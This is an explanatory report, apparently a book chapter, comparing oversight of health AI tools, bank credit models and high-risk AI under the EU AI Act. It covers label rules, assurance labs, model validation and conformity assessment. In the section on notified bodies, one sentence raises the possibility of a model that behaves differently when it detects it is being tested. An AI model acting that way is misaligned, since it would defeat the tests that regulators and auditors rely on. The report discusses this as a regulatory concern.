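US hospitals have no equivalent of DCB0160, though a federal nondiscrimination rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk that such tools discriminate against patients. A rule about health record software has also given them some help for the past two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification program for that software. The program is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

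ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, extended the program to predictive tools. Its definition covers any technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output that supports a decision. From January 2025, a developer that supplied such a tool with its certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data behind it, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. People often call this information a model card or a label. The developer also had to apply risk management to the tool.

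The rule had a large gap because the developer of the record software didn't have to supply a label for a tool the hospital bought from another company. C&M Health Law's *Taking a closer look at ONC's AI transparency regulations* (2024) notes that this was true even when the tool's output appeared inside the certified software.

Private bodies authorised by ONC certify the software. Under the criterion in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the source attributes "must be supported". A certifier can therefore check that the software displays the required items and that the developer has supplied them. It doesn't repeat the developer's tests, so certification doesn't show that the information is accurate. For some items, including performance on data from elsewhere, the developer could comply by stating that the information wasn't available.

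Even so, a label was useful to anyone assessing the risk at a hospital. If it showed that the developer had tested the tool only on emergency patients, a hospital like Birchwood would know to run its own trial first. If the item on outside performance was blank, the hospital would at least know to ask about it.

### Why the label is going

In December 2025 ONC proposed dropping the labels and the developers' risk management duty as part of a wider rule, HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria and revised seven, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC made the rule final on October 26, 2026. The final version removes 14 criteria instead of 34 and keeps basic privacy and security requirements that ONC had planned to cut, but it still removes the labels. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress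 on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. In its proposal, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts savings from the whole rule at $108.1 million a year, which doesn't show what the labels cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record software, welcomed the final rule in general terms.

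A large majority of those who commented on the labels opposed removing them. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy, govern and monitor software, not bedside clinicians. That is a good answer to ONC's point about clinicians, since a label can affect which tools a hospital buys even if few clinicians read it. The argument would be stronger with evidence that hospitals had rejected or restricted tools because of their labels, though the labels had been compulsory for less than two years.

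ONC's argument about the FDA is weaker. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's review. For those tools, the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left. That rule concerns unfair treatment, so it would not address the danger from a sepsis tool that missed two-thirds of cases equally in every group of patients.

Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 items in their contracts, and again with every update. A large hospital group can insist on this more easily than a rural hospital that relies on the developer's record software and has little bargaining power.

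### The laboratories that were going to test products

While ONC was asking developers to describe their tools, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) wanted outsiders to test them. CHAI is a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and startups. In January 2024, *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed a network of laboratories to evaluate health AI. Two of the nine co-authors were federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, who then headed ONC. Both also joined CHAI's board as non-voting members.

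CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* sets out a plan for laboratories to measure a model's accuracy, compare its performance across groups of patients, simulate its use in a hospital, test whether staff could work with it and monitor it afterwards. CHAI would certify the laboratories under ISO 17025, the international competence standard for testing laboratories, and the results would be public. CHAI hoped to help small and rural hospitals in particular, because many can't test models themselves.

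Independent laboratories were needed. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said the agency lacked the staff to oversee the technology alone. Researchers in Michigan found weaknesses in Epic's first sepsis model after hundreds of hospitals had installed it, and an independent laboratory might have found them before then.

Politico reported in March 2024 that CHAI expected major universities to host the laboratories, but that some of them were developing AI products or helping technology companies to do so (Reader, 2024). Julie Yoo of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that these universities could end up judging their own competitors. Her firm invests in startups, so it had its own interest in the matter, but the conflict she described was genuine. Other critics worried that CHAI's large members, including Google and Microsoft, would shape the rules to suit themselves.

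Shamim Nemati of the University of California San Diego raised a more fundamental problem, saying that AI needs testing in many settings and tuning wherever a hospital installs it. He wanted trials at several sites under government regulation. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that tests on past records would cost less than trials. They would, but they can't show whether nurses answer the alerts.

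Republican members of Congress wrote to the FDA in June 2024 to warn it against handing its responsibilities to CHAI, and Tazbaz and Tripathi left the board in July. In October about 80 people from member organisations met to discuss the laboratories. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, attendees were still asking who the main customers would be and who would pay. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

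CHAI certified its first validator, BeeKeeperAI, in May 2025. The company would test models for heart failure on patient records from Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* shows that this differed greatly from the original plan. The model's developer would pay for the testing and could decide whether to publish the results. Mount Sinai was also an investor in BeeKeeperAI. No model was being tested or waiting to be tested yet, and hospitals couldn't use the service to test a model on their own patients.

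The missing local test matters most here. The second Epic model's accuracy varied so much between health systems that even a fully independent laboratory's score would not have shown how accurate the model was at Birchwood. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is your algorithm ready for prime time* (2024) had already argued that a national network would fall short if it ignored local workflows, but that a laboratory at every hospital would put smaller hospitals at a disadvantage.

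By February 2026 CHAI had abandoned the laboratories, and Anderson called the idea a misstep. He says it collapsed in early 2025, after conversations with hospitals. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI concluded that its members wanted help monitoring AI tools after deployment more than help testing them before purchase, and it turned to companies that sell software for managing AI.

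Opposition from federal officials made a return to the old plan unlikely. In October 2025 HHS Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary publicly accused CHAI of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body, and said taxpayers would not fund assurance laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition. But if Anderson's dates are right, the plan had already failed by then. Anderson has an obvious reason to say that CHAI listened to its members. However, the lack of models waiting at BeeKeeperAI also suggests that few developers wanted to pay for a test that might embarrass them.

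Narrower projects survive, such as the laboratory that the American Heart Association is working on with the company Dandelion Health, which will validate predictive AI for heart disease and related conditions. Agreeing on what a good result would be is easier within a single field of medicine.

### Certifying the hospital instead

In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, the independent organisation that accredits many US hospitals, also published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June 2026. The certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, safety and performance monitoring, and staff training. CHAI published playbooks in May that explain how to meet the requirements.

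The certification applies to the organisation. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certification does not validate or certify individual tools, and the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) adds that it does not evaluate particular uses. It therefore resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate more than an FDA authorisation. A surveyor can confirm that Birchwood has a committee, a policy and a procedure for monitoring its tools, and these checks are all assurance.

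In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey group with 18 hospitals, became the first to earn the certificate. Healthcare Dive reports that the process took three weeks. That is too short to assess every AI tool on every ward, which the Joint Commission had not promised to do. The group had used its own AI governance framework for four years, so most of what the Joint Commission wanted to see may already have existed. Fees depend on the applicant's type and size.

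Good governance should still make a dangerous use easier to catch. If Birchwood monitors its sepsis tool as the certification expects, somebody will notice that nurses act on only 40% of the alarms. The certificate provides stronger assurance if the surveyor asks to see one such case from start to finish, including the hospital's response.

The guidance also assumes that hospitals can get information from vendors. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) summarises it as advising hospitals to request model cards and data on bias, and to test tools on local data. However, from December 28, ONC will no longer require developers of health record software to supply those model cards.

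| Who checks | What they examine | Task | Does it cover Birchwood's ward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FDA** | The maker's evidence for the intended use | Risk review, with the FDA's own decision on benefits and risks | No |
| **EU notified body** | Quality system and technical documentation | Assurance and risk review | No |
| **Maker, under DCB0129** | Hazards of the product | First-party risk assessment | Only as conditions for safe use |
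| **Hospital, under DCB0160** | Hazards of using the product there | First-party risk assessment | Yes |
| **ONC-authorised certifier** | Whether the developer supplied the label | Assurance | No |
| **CHAI laboratory, as planned** | The model's performance, mainly on the laboratory's records | Mainly assurance | No |
| **Joint Commission** | How the hospital governs its AI | Assurance | Only through the hospital's own monitoring |

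### What a hospital without data scientists can do

In the United States, then, most of the assessment of a particular use falls to the hospital. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in a larger system were more likely to test. ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey gave higher shares, about four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias.

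These are hospitals' own answers, and they don't show how good the tests were. But Califf said "I don't know of a single health system in the U.S." that is capable of the necessary validation, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). He and the surveys may both be right if many hospitals run some kind of test but few run a thorough one.

A small hospital can't match the large published studies, but it can find out whether a tool fails badly. A nurse could take the records of the last 100 patients with sepsis and count how many the tool flagged before staff had started treatment. At 15 minutes per record, that takes 25 hours. If the tool flagged 45 in time, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 35% and 55%. If the hospital expected 80% on the same measure, based on the maker's file, something is clearly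 wrong. If the tool had flagged 76, the hospital couldn't tell whether the shortfall was due to chance or to differences between its patients and the maker's.

As in a larger study, the hospital should define sepsis and "in time" beforehand and, if it can, run the tool without showing its alerts to clinicians. Even then, 100 records are far too few to show whether the tool works for a small group such as transplant patients. A hospital with many transplant patients would have to review their records separately.

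Once the tool is live, the nurse could then read 100 recent alerts and count how many patients had sepsis and how many alerts staff acted on. This takes no statistical training, and it would have exposed Birchwood's main problem.

Hospitals can also record when staff overrule the software. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI hadn't (22 of every 38). Calculating that rate requires a record of both decisions. A hospital's log of ignored and overruled alerts would be just as informative, provided staff also note their reasons.

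The small hospital can get outside help with some of the work. Epic has released free software, seismometer, that helps hospitals measure a model on their own data. Its code is public, so an outsider can check how it calculates the results, which is some protection when the seller of the model also supplies the measuring tool. A neighbouring hospital with similar patients and the same version of the model may be willing to share its findings. A university team could review the small hospital's test in a few days.

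A hospital that can't manage even this could limit the alerts to the emergency department, where Dutta and colleagues found the second Epic model most accurate, and keep its routine checks everywhere. If nobody can spare 25 hours to read the records, the hospital would probably do better to leave the tool switched off.

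## Bank models: validation, internal audit and supervision

Large US banks employ people whose main job is to find faults in the models the bank uses. This work, called validation, involves testing and critically analysing a model to judge whether it performs as expected for its use. Banks rely on models to decide who gets a loan, spot fraud and estimate how much capital they need, so an undetected fault can be expensive.

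From 2011, the main guide to validation was SR 11-7, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On April 17, 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 divides the work in much the same way but gives banks far more freedom in how they do it.

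### Four jobs

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets uses a credit-scoring model for car loans. The model estimates the probability that an applicant will default within two years, and the bank refuses applicants whose estimate is too high. Four groups should each catch different faults.

| Who | Task | A fault they should catch |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | Build the model and test whether it works as intended | An error in the code counts some applicants' income twice. |
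| **Validators** | Judge how reliable the model is for this use, and where its limits lie | The developers used data on branch customers, but most applicants now come through a website. |
| **Internal auditors** | Judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff carry out its policies | Bank policy requires validation before first use, but the lending team launched the model without it. |
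| **Supervisors** | Examine whether the bank manages its risks safely and within the law | The bank has 300 important models and two validators. |

Validators start from the developers' documents, as a risk reviewer does, but they also run their own tests and recommend limits on how the bank uses the model, so their work combines risk review with part of a risk assessment. Internal auditors don't repeat the validators' work. Comparing the dates of validations with the bank's policy is close to assurance, though the auditors are insiders. Deciding whether the validations were rigorous takes more judgement, because the auditors must know enough about models to recognise a superficial validation. Under the 2011 guidance, an auditor who had helped to validate models couldn't also assess the bank's overall system for managing them.

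### How much risk a model carries

The agencies treat a model's overall risk as depending on its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, including its complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Materiality is determined by the bank's exposure to the model and the model's purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. As for purpose, a model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't.

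The bank's scoring model has the same inherent risk whether it is used to approve $4 billion of car loans or to choose which customers receive a leaflet, but its materiality is much greater for the loans. A sound model can still be risky if the bank misuses it, for instance by applying the car-loan score to mortgages. The agencies also want banks to consider models together, because one faulty feed of credit records could distort loan approvals, credit limits and loss estimates at the same time.

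A bank may decide that a model is immaterial and then do little more than keep it on a list and monitor its performance, which leaves more effort for the models that matter. But this also tempts the bank to call too many models immaterial, just as railway companies classed nearly all their changes as insignificant, so a supervisor has good reason to check some of these models.

The definition of model risk has also narrowed. In 2011 it was the potential for "adverse consequences" from incorrect or misused models, and in 2026 this became "adverse financial consequences". If the scoring model leads the bank to wrongly refuse a car loan to a nurse who needs the car to get to work, the harm to the nurse counts as model risk under the 2026 definition only if it also costs the bank money. Fair-lending law still forbids the bank to discriminate, but it doesn't cover every mistaken refusal.

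### Effective challenge

Validation does little good if nobody acts on it. The agencies want banks to have "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and get the model changed where necessary. These experts need the knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. For example, an analyst who notices that the scoring model was built on the wrong customers needs enough standing that the head of lending can't ignore them, and a senior executive who could stop the launch needs to understand the statistics.

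The 2011 version described the same idea as a combination of incentives, competence and influence. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested tying validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their validations, and looking for cases in which the bank had changed a model because of a validation. Looking for such cases is a good test because a bank with none probably has weak validators, unless its developers are exceptionally good.

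This power to change things distinguishes bank validators from many outside reviewers. METR or a railway AsBo can object, but the developer or operator can go ahead anyway. In 2011 the agencies wanted banks to reject models with flaws too severe to fix, and to give risk-control staff the authority to restrict a model's use.

### Validating the credit-scoring model

Validators first assess the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense for its use. For the car-loan model, they would ask why the developers chose each input and whether past borrowers resemble today's applicants. They would also change one input slightly and see how much the score changes. If an extra $100 of annual income cuts the estimated risk in half, something is wrong. Theory may help little with a complex machine-learning model, so the 2026 guidance lets validators rely instead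 on measures of which inputs drive the result, or on comparisons with other models.

Almost every credit-scoring model is built on incomplete data, because the bank knows whether the people it lent to repaid but not whether the people it refused would have. The developers must therefore guess how the model performs on applicants unlike those the bank used to accept, and validators should examine that guess closely.

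The second part is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the bank made 10,000 loans two years ago and sorted them into three bands by predicted risk.

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 52 (1.3%) |
| **Medium** | 4,000 | 120 (3%) | 156 (3.9%) |
| **High** | 2,000 | 240 (12%) | 312 (15.6%) |
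| **All** | 10,000 | 400 | 520 |

The model ranked the bands correctly, so it would pass a test of ranking alone, but every band had 30% more defaults than predicted. If the predictions had been right and borrowers had defaulted independently of one another, the total number of defaults would have fallen between about 362 and 438 in 95% of cases. Borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the true range is wider, and validators would have to find out whether the excess came from the economy or the model. Whatever the cause, if the bank breaks even at a default rate of 13%, it lost money on the high-risk band while believing that the band was profitable.

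This comparison takes two years, and by then the bank may have made thousands more bad loans. In 2011 the agencies also recommended early-warning measures, such as the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months. They warned that testing a model on past records set aside during development is no substitute for comparing its forecasts with later results.

The third part, monitoring, continues as long as the bank uses the model. Validators watch for changes in the applicants, the loans or the economy that could make the model less accurate. They can compare its scores with those of a credit bureau, although close agreement may only mean that both rely on the same records.

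Overrides are another good source of evidence. Suppose loan officers approved 300 applicants whom the model would have refused, with an average predicted default rate of 20%. About 60 should have defaulted, but only 24 did. The officers evidently had information that the model doesn't use, perhaps that a local employer has started hiring again, and the bank should try to find out what it was. The 2011 guidance covered overrides in some detail. SR 26-2 no longer mentions them, although they are still just as informative.

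### What changed in 2026

In 2011 the agencies wanted validators to have no stake in whether a model passed, and they discussed reporting lines and pay at length. They now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) calls this a notable shift. It is less of a reversal than it sounds, because the agencies already called independence "not an end in itself" in 2011 and still require enough of it for effective challenge.

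The agencies are right that a separate department can approve bad models. But an examiner can check an organisation chart in a few minutes, whereas judging rigour means working through validations and noticing what is missing. Putting quality ahead of separation therefore works well only if supervisors have enough people who understand models.

The second change is that those supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from SR 26-2. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds a careless validation that hasn't yet caused any losses may struggle to show either.

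The new guidance is also mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion, according to Orrick. It may still be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. Banks are no longer expected to review every model at least once a year.

Finally, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other machine-learning models. The $80 billion bank could follow it for its scoring model, but not for an assistant that reads applicants' bank statements and summarises them for a loan officer. If the bank feeds those summaries into the score, the guidance covers only part of the lending decision. For the excluded part, the agencies tell banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management.

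### Was the old guidance too strict?

The law firm Davis Polk says examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. This suggests that banks spent money on satisfying examiners when they could have spent it on their riskiest models. Orrick reports that examiners who applied the guidance too rigidly were a particular problem for small banks.

Even so, the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA (2025)), a trade group, told the White House's science office in October 2025 that the guidance was still an effective foundation and that clarifying it would make it easier to adopt AI. Avoiding models also has drawbacks, since a bank without a good scoring model has to fall back on cruder rules or loan officers' opinions, which can also be wrong or unfair.

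American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old guidance, SR 11-7, fitted large language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it for these systems without supplying a replacement. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator. But when several AI agents pass work to one another, an early mistake can spread through the process, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result.

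Both sides can cite the bank stress of 2023. *The Model Has Changed*, a paper by Boyadjiev, Pleune and Kong from the consultancy Protiviti, notes that regulators identified weak models of interest-rate risk as a key contributor. SR 11-7 was in force at the time, which is some evidence that detailed guidance doesn't guarantee good models. It could equally mean that supervisors should have pressed banks harder to fix their models, in which case giving supervisors less power is a mistake.

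The change is part of a wider retreat from supervisory criticism. In February 2026 the head of the OCC told banks that the agency was reviewing its outstanding confidential warnings to focus on material financial risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has since urged regulators to scrap policies that make such criticism harder, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

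### Supervising AI without a standard

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they promised a request for information (a public call for comments) on banks' use of AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said it would come "in the near future", but there was no sign of it by early December 2026, nearly eight months later.

Examiners have started without it. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they were already asking about AI during routine examinations in June. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September an association of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

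On November 4 the OCC (2026) published its own framework for examiners, prepared with the help of AI. The framework uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence" for all AI but mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC suggests that examiners focus on the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication. A simple program that can send payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

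One of the framework's six pillars is "Assurance", by which the OCC means evidence that controls continue to work. A bank could satisfy this pillar without a third party, because the evidence can come from its own tests and internal auditors. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new expectations and that banks may vary how independent their checks are depending on how the AI is used. Banks now know roughly what examiners will ask about AI agents, but not which answers they will accept.

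### Models the bank can't open

Many banks buy their scoring models from vendors, who may refuse to reveal the code, method or data behind them. The bank is still responsible for the loans it makes. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool is in the same position. The agencies say a bank must validate a model even if it bought it.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank using a vendor's model was expected to obtain the vendor's test results and a statement of the model's limits, then validate its own use of the model. A validator who can't read the code can still give the model made-up applicants who differ only in income and compare their scores. The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators still expect banks to understand a vendor model's design, data and performance, and to check its results over time.

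The bank's own outcomes are the best evidence because the vendor can't choose them, but a small bank has few. If it makes 500 loans with the same mix of risks as in the table, the model predicts 20 defaults, and chance alone could produce between about 12 and 28. If the model underestimated defaults by as much as before, there would be about 26. The small bank couldn't distinguish that from bad luck, though the $80 billion bank would easily detect the fault.

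A small bank could hire an outside validator, but that person may not see the code either. Boyadjiev and colleagues recommend contracts that subject vendor models to validation and require enough documentation for the bank to understand them. Their firm has a commercial interest in validation, but the advice is sound. A bank has the most bargaining power before it signs. The contract should also require the vendor to notify the bank of updates.

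However, a bank can't pass all responsibility for a model to outsiders. In 2011 the agencies wanted someone inside the bank to be able to understand and evaluate an outside validator's results. Suing the vendor may not recover much, because contracts cap its liability at 12 months of fees, according to American Banker. That could be a tiny fraction of the losses on a large loan portfolio.

### The UK's approach

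The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its own principles, SS1/23, in 2023. They resemble SR 11-7 more than SR 26-2. Independent validation is one of the five principles, and each bank must make a named senior manager accountable for managing model risk. For a vendor's model, the bank should satisfy itself that the validation met its internal standards, and should monitor the model's performance using the bank's own outcomes.

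SS1/23 applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so it also leaves out many small banks. But it doesn't exclude generative AI, and its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs as well as numbers. Its principles are expectations and not rules, though the UK regulator hasn't ruled out criticising banks that depart from them.

### Validators on the bank's payroll

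In both countries, most validators are independent of the people who built the model but work for the bank that uses it, so they aren't third parties. Whether an employee can be independent enough is a difficult question, but using in-house validators has consequences even when they are honest.

The bank's own validators can see the loan records, talk to the loan officers and return every month, which an outside firm could do only at great expense. They also have a strong reason to find errors that cost the bank money. The excess defaults in the table would probably alarm the head of lending as much as they would alarm the validators.

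However, validators write for the bank's managers. An applicant, an investor or another bank usually can't read the validation and has to trust that supervisors have reviewed it. If supervisors review validations less often, or can't require the bank to fix problems, outsiders have less reason for that trust, even if the validators work as hard as before.

Validators are also less likely to notice harm that never appears in the bank's accounts. The bank has a record of borrowers who default, but when the model wrongly refuses applicants, they go elsewhere and the bank never learns of the mistake. It could estimate how often this happens by lending to a random sample of applicants who fall just short of the cut-off and counting how many repay. But some of those borrowers would default, and a bank with plenty of other customers may see no reason to pay for the experiment.

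## Audits and risk assessments in AI and platform law

Applicants wrongly refused by a bank's model usually can't read the bank's validation of that model. Several newer laws require companies to hire an outside assessor, publish results, or both. The EU's AI Act covers AI it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and tools for hiring or lending. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms. New York City has a law on hiring tools, and Illinois has one on developers of the most powerful AI models. Six of those developers have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

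| Rule | Who assesses the risk | Who checks | Against what | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, most listed uses** | Provider | The provider itself | The Act's requirements | Regulators, on request |
| **AI Act, some biometric systems and many medical devices** | Provider | Notified body | The Act's requirements, plus any product law | The provider, and regulators on request |
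| **AI Act, impact assessment** | Certain deployers | Nobody beforehand | Six required items | A regulator, and the public in summary if the deployer is a public authority |
| **Digital Services Act** | Platform | Outside auditor, every year | The Act's duties, often with the platform's own benchmarks | Regulators, and the public with redactions |
| **New York City** | Nobody | Independent auditor, every year | A formula with no pass mark | The public, in summary |
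| **Illinois** | Developer | Outside auditor, every year from 2028 | The law and the developer's own framework | The state and the public, with redactions |
| **White House accord** | Developer | External auditor | Not yet fixed | A committee of the company's board |

Wherever these rules require a risk assessment, the organisation that builds or uses the system carries it out. Outside parties only carry out checks, and some check very little.

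### Providers that check themselves

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then add safeguards and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

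This is a real risk assessment, but Article 9 limits it to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The maker of the sepsis tool might have to warn hospitals that a nurse must be free to answer alerts, but it wouldn't have to find out whether Birchwood has such a nurse.

The provider must also show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 9. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider does this assessment itself, without a notified body, for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and education. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps: the provider verifies that its quality system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation,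 and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes.

Self-assessment is cheap, and nobody knows the system better than its provider. But a provider that overlooked a risk in its Article 9 assessment will probably overlook it again when checking that assessment. Regulators can demand the documentation later, but by then people may already have lost jobs or loans.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, follow a different rule. A provider can either check its own system or use a notified body if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If those standards don't exist yet, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body unless it has followed substitute specifications from the Commission. When police or immigration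 authorities will use the system, a public regulator replaces the notified body.

The Act is therefore less strict about requiring an outside assessor when the written criteria are more detailed. Detailed criteria make assessors' answers more consistent only if the assessors are honest and careful, which a standard can't guarantee. The Commission can extend third-party assessment to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

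A provider can also decide that its system isn't high-risk, even though its use is on the list, if the system poses no significant risk of harm. It must register the system and document its reasons, which regulators can ask to see. In 2026 the European Union kept this registration duty but reduced the information providers must enter. European railway companies had a similar choice and classed nearly all their changes as insignificant. AI providers may behave better, but they have the same reason to avoid the formal process.

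### What a notified body can demand

A notified body that checks the sepsis tool under the medical device rules will also have to check it against the AI Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the body gets full access, where relevant, to the data used to train and test the tool, and it can require more evidence or tests. If it finds that the tool fails the requirements because of poor training data, the maker has to retrain the model before applying again.

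The most useful provision requires a notified body to carry out adequate tests itself if it isn't satisfied with the maker's tests. In the breast implant case, TÜV Rheinland had the power to examine the product but no general duty to do so. The AI Act imposes a duty to test, but only when the notified body has doubts about the maker's tests, so a body that is easily satisfied may never run its own.

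The notified body can inspect the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has tried all other reasonable means and explained why they weren't enough. This limit matters little for the sepsis tool, because running the tool on new patient records would show most of what the notified body needs to know. It could matter more for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

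A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plans, and both carry the risk that many small, permitted changes add up to a large one.

### The deployer's impact assessment

The AI Act comes closest to requiring an assessment like Birchwood's in Article 27 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 27* page). Article 27 requires certain organisations to assess a listed high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

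A European bank with a credit-scoring model would have to describe its lending process, how long and how often it will use the model, and which groups the model is likely to affect. It would then set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, how staff will oversee the model, and what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. This could reveal the harm to good borrowers whom the model refuses, which bank validation tends to miss.

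However, the six required items don't include an estimate of how likely each harm is, or a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A bank could write "Some applicants may be wrongly refused" without finding out whether that means 1% or 20% of them. No outsider has to review the assessment. The bank sends the results to a regulator, the market surveillance authority, but doesn't need its approval before using the model.

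In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier impact assessment or on one from the provider. This saves work when the cases really are similar, but the sepsis example shows how different two places with the same tool can be. In 2026, the European Union also changed Article 27 so that deployers can refer to, or copy from, the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. That reduces duplication, but a privacy assessment may contain little about mistaken refusals.

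Article 27 of the AI Act probably wouldn't require a public hospital to do an impact assessment before using the sepsis tool in its transplant ward. The article applies to the uses on the Act's list, and most medical devices are high-risk because they fall under EU product law instead. Emergency triage is on the list, so the hospital would have to assess a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first.

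### Later dates and older systems

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The 2026 amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the rules for listed high-risk uses would have started. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists risk management and conformity assessments among the postponed duties. The EU said it postponed the duties because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

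The AI Act is more lenient toward systems already on the market. If the maker sells the first copy of its sepsis tool in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The medical device rules still apply. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must meet the high-risk requirements by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't significantly changed.

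The exemption avoids unfairly forcing every hospital to stop using a tool immediately. But it also gives the maker a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when a redesign would reduce false alarms, because the redesign could make the whole Act apply to that product.

### Annual audits of large platforms

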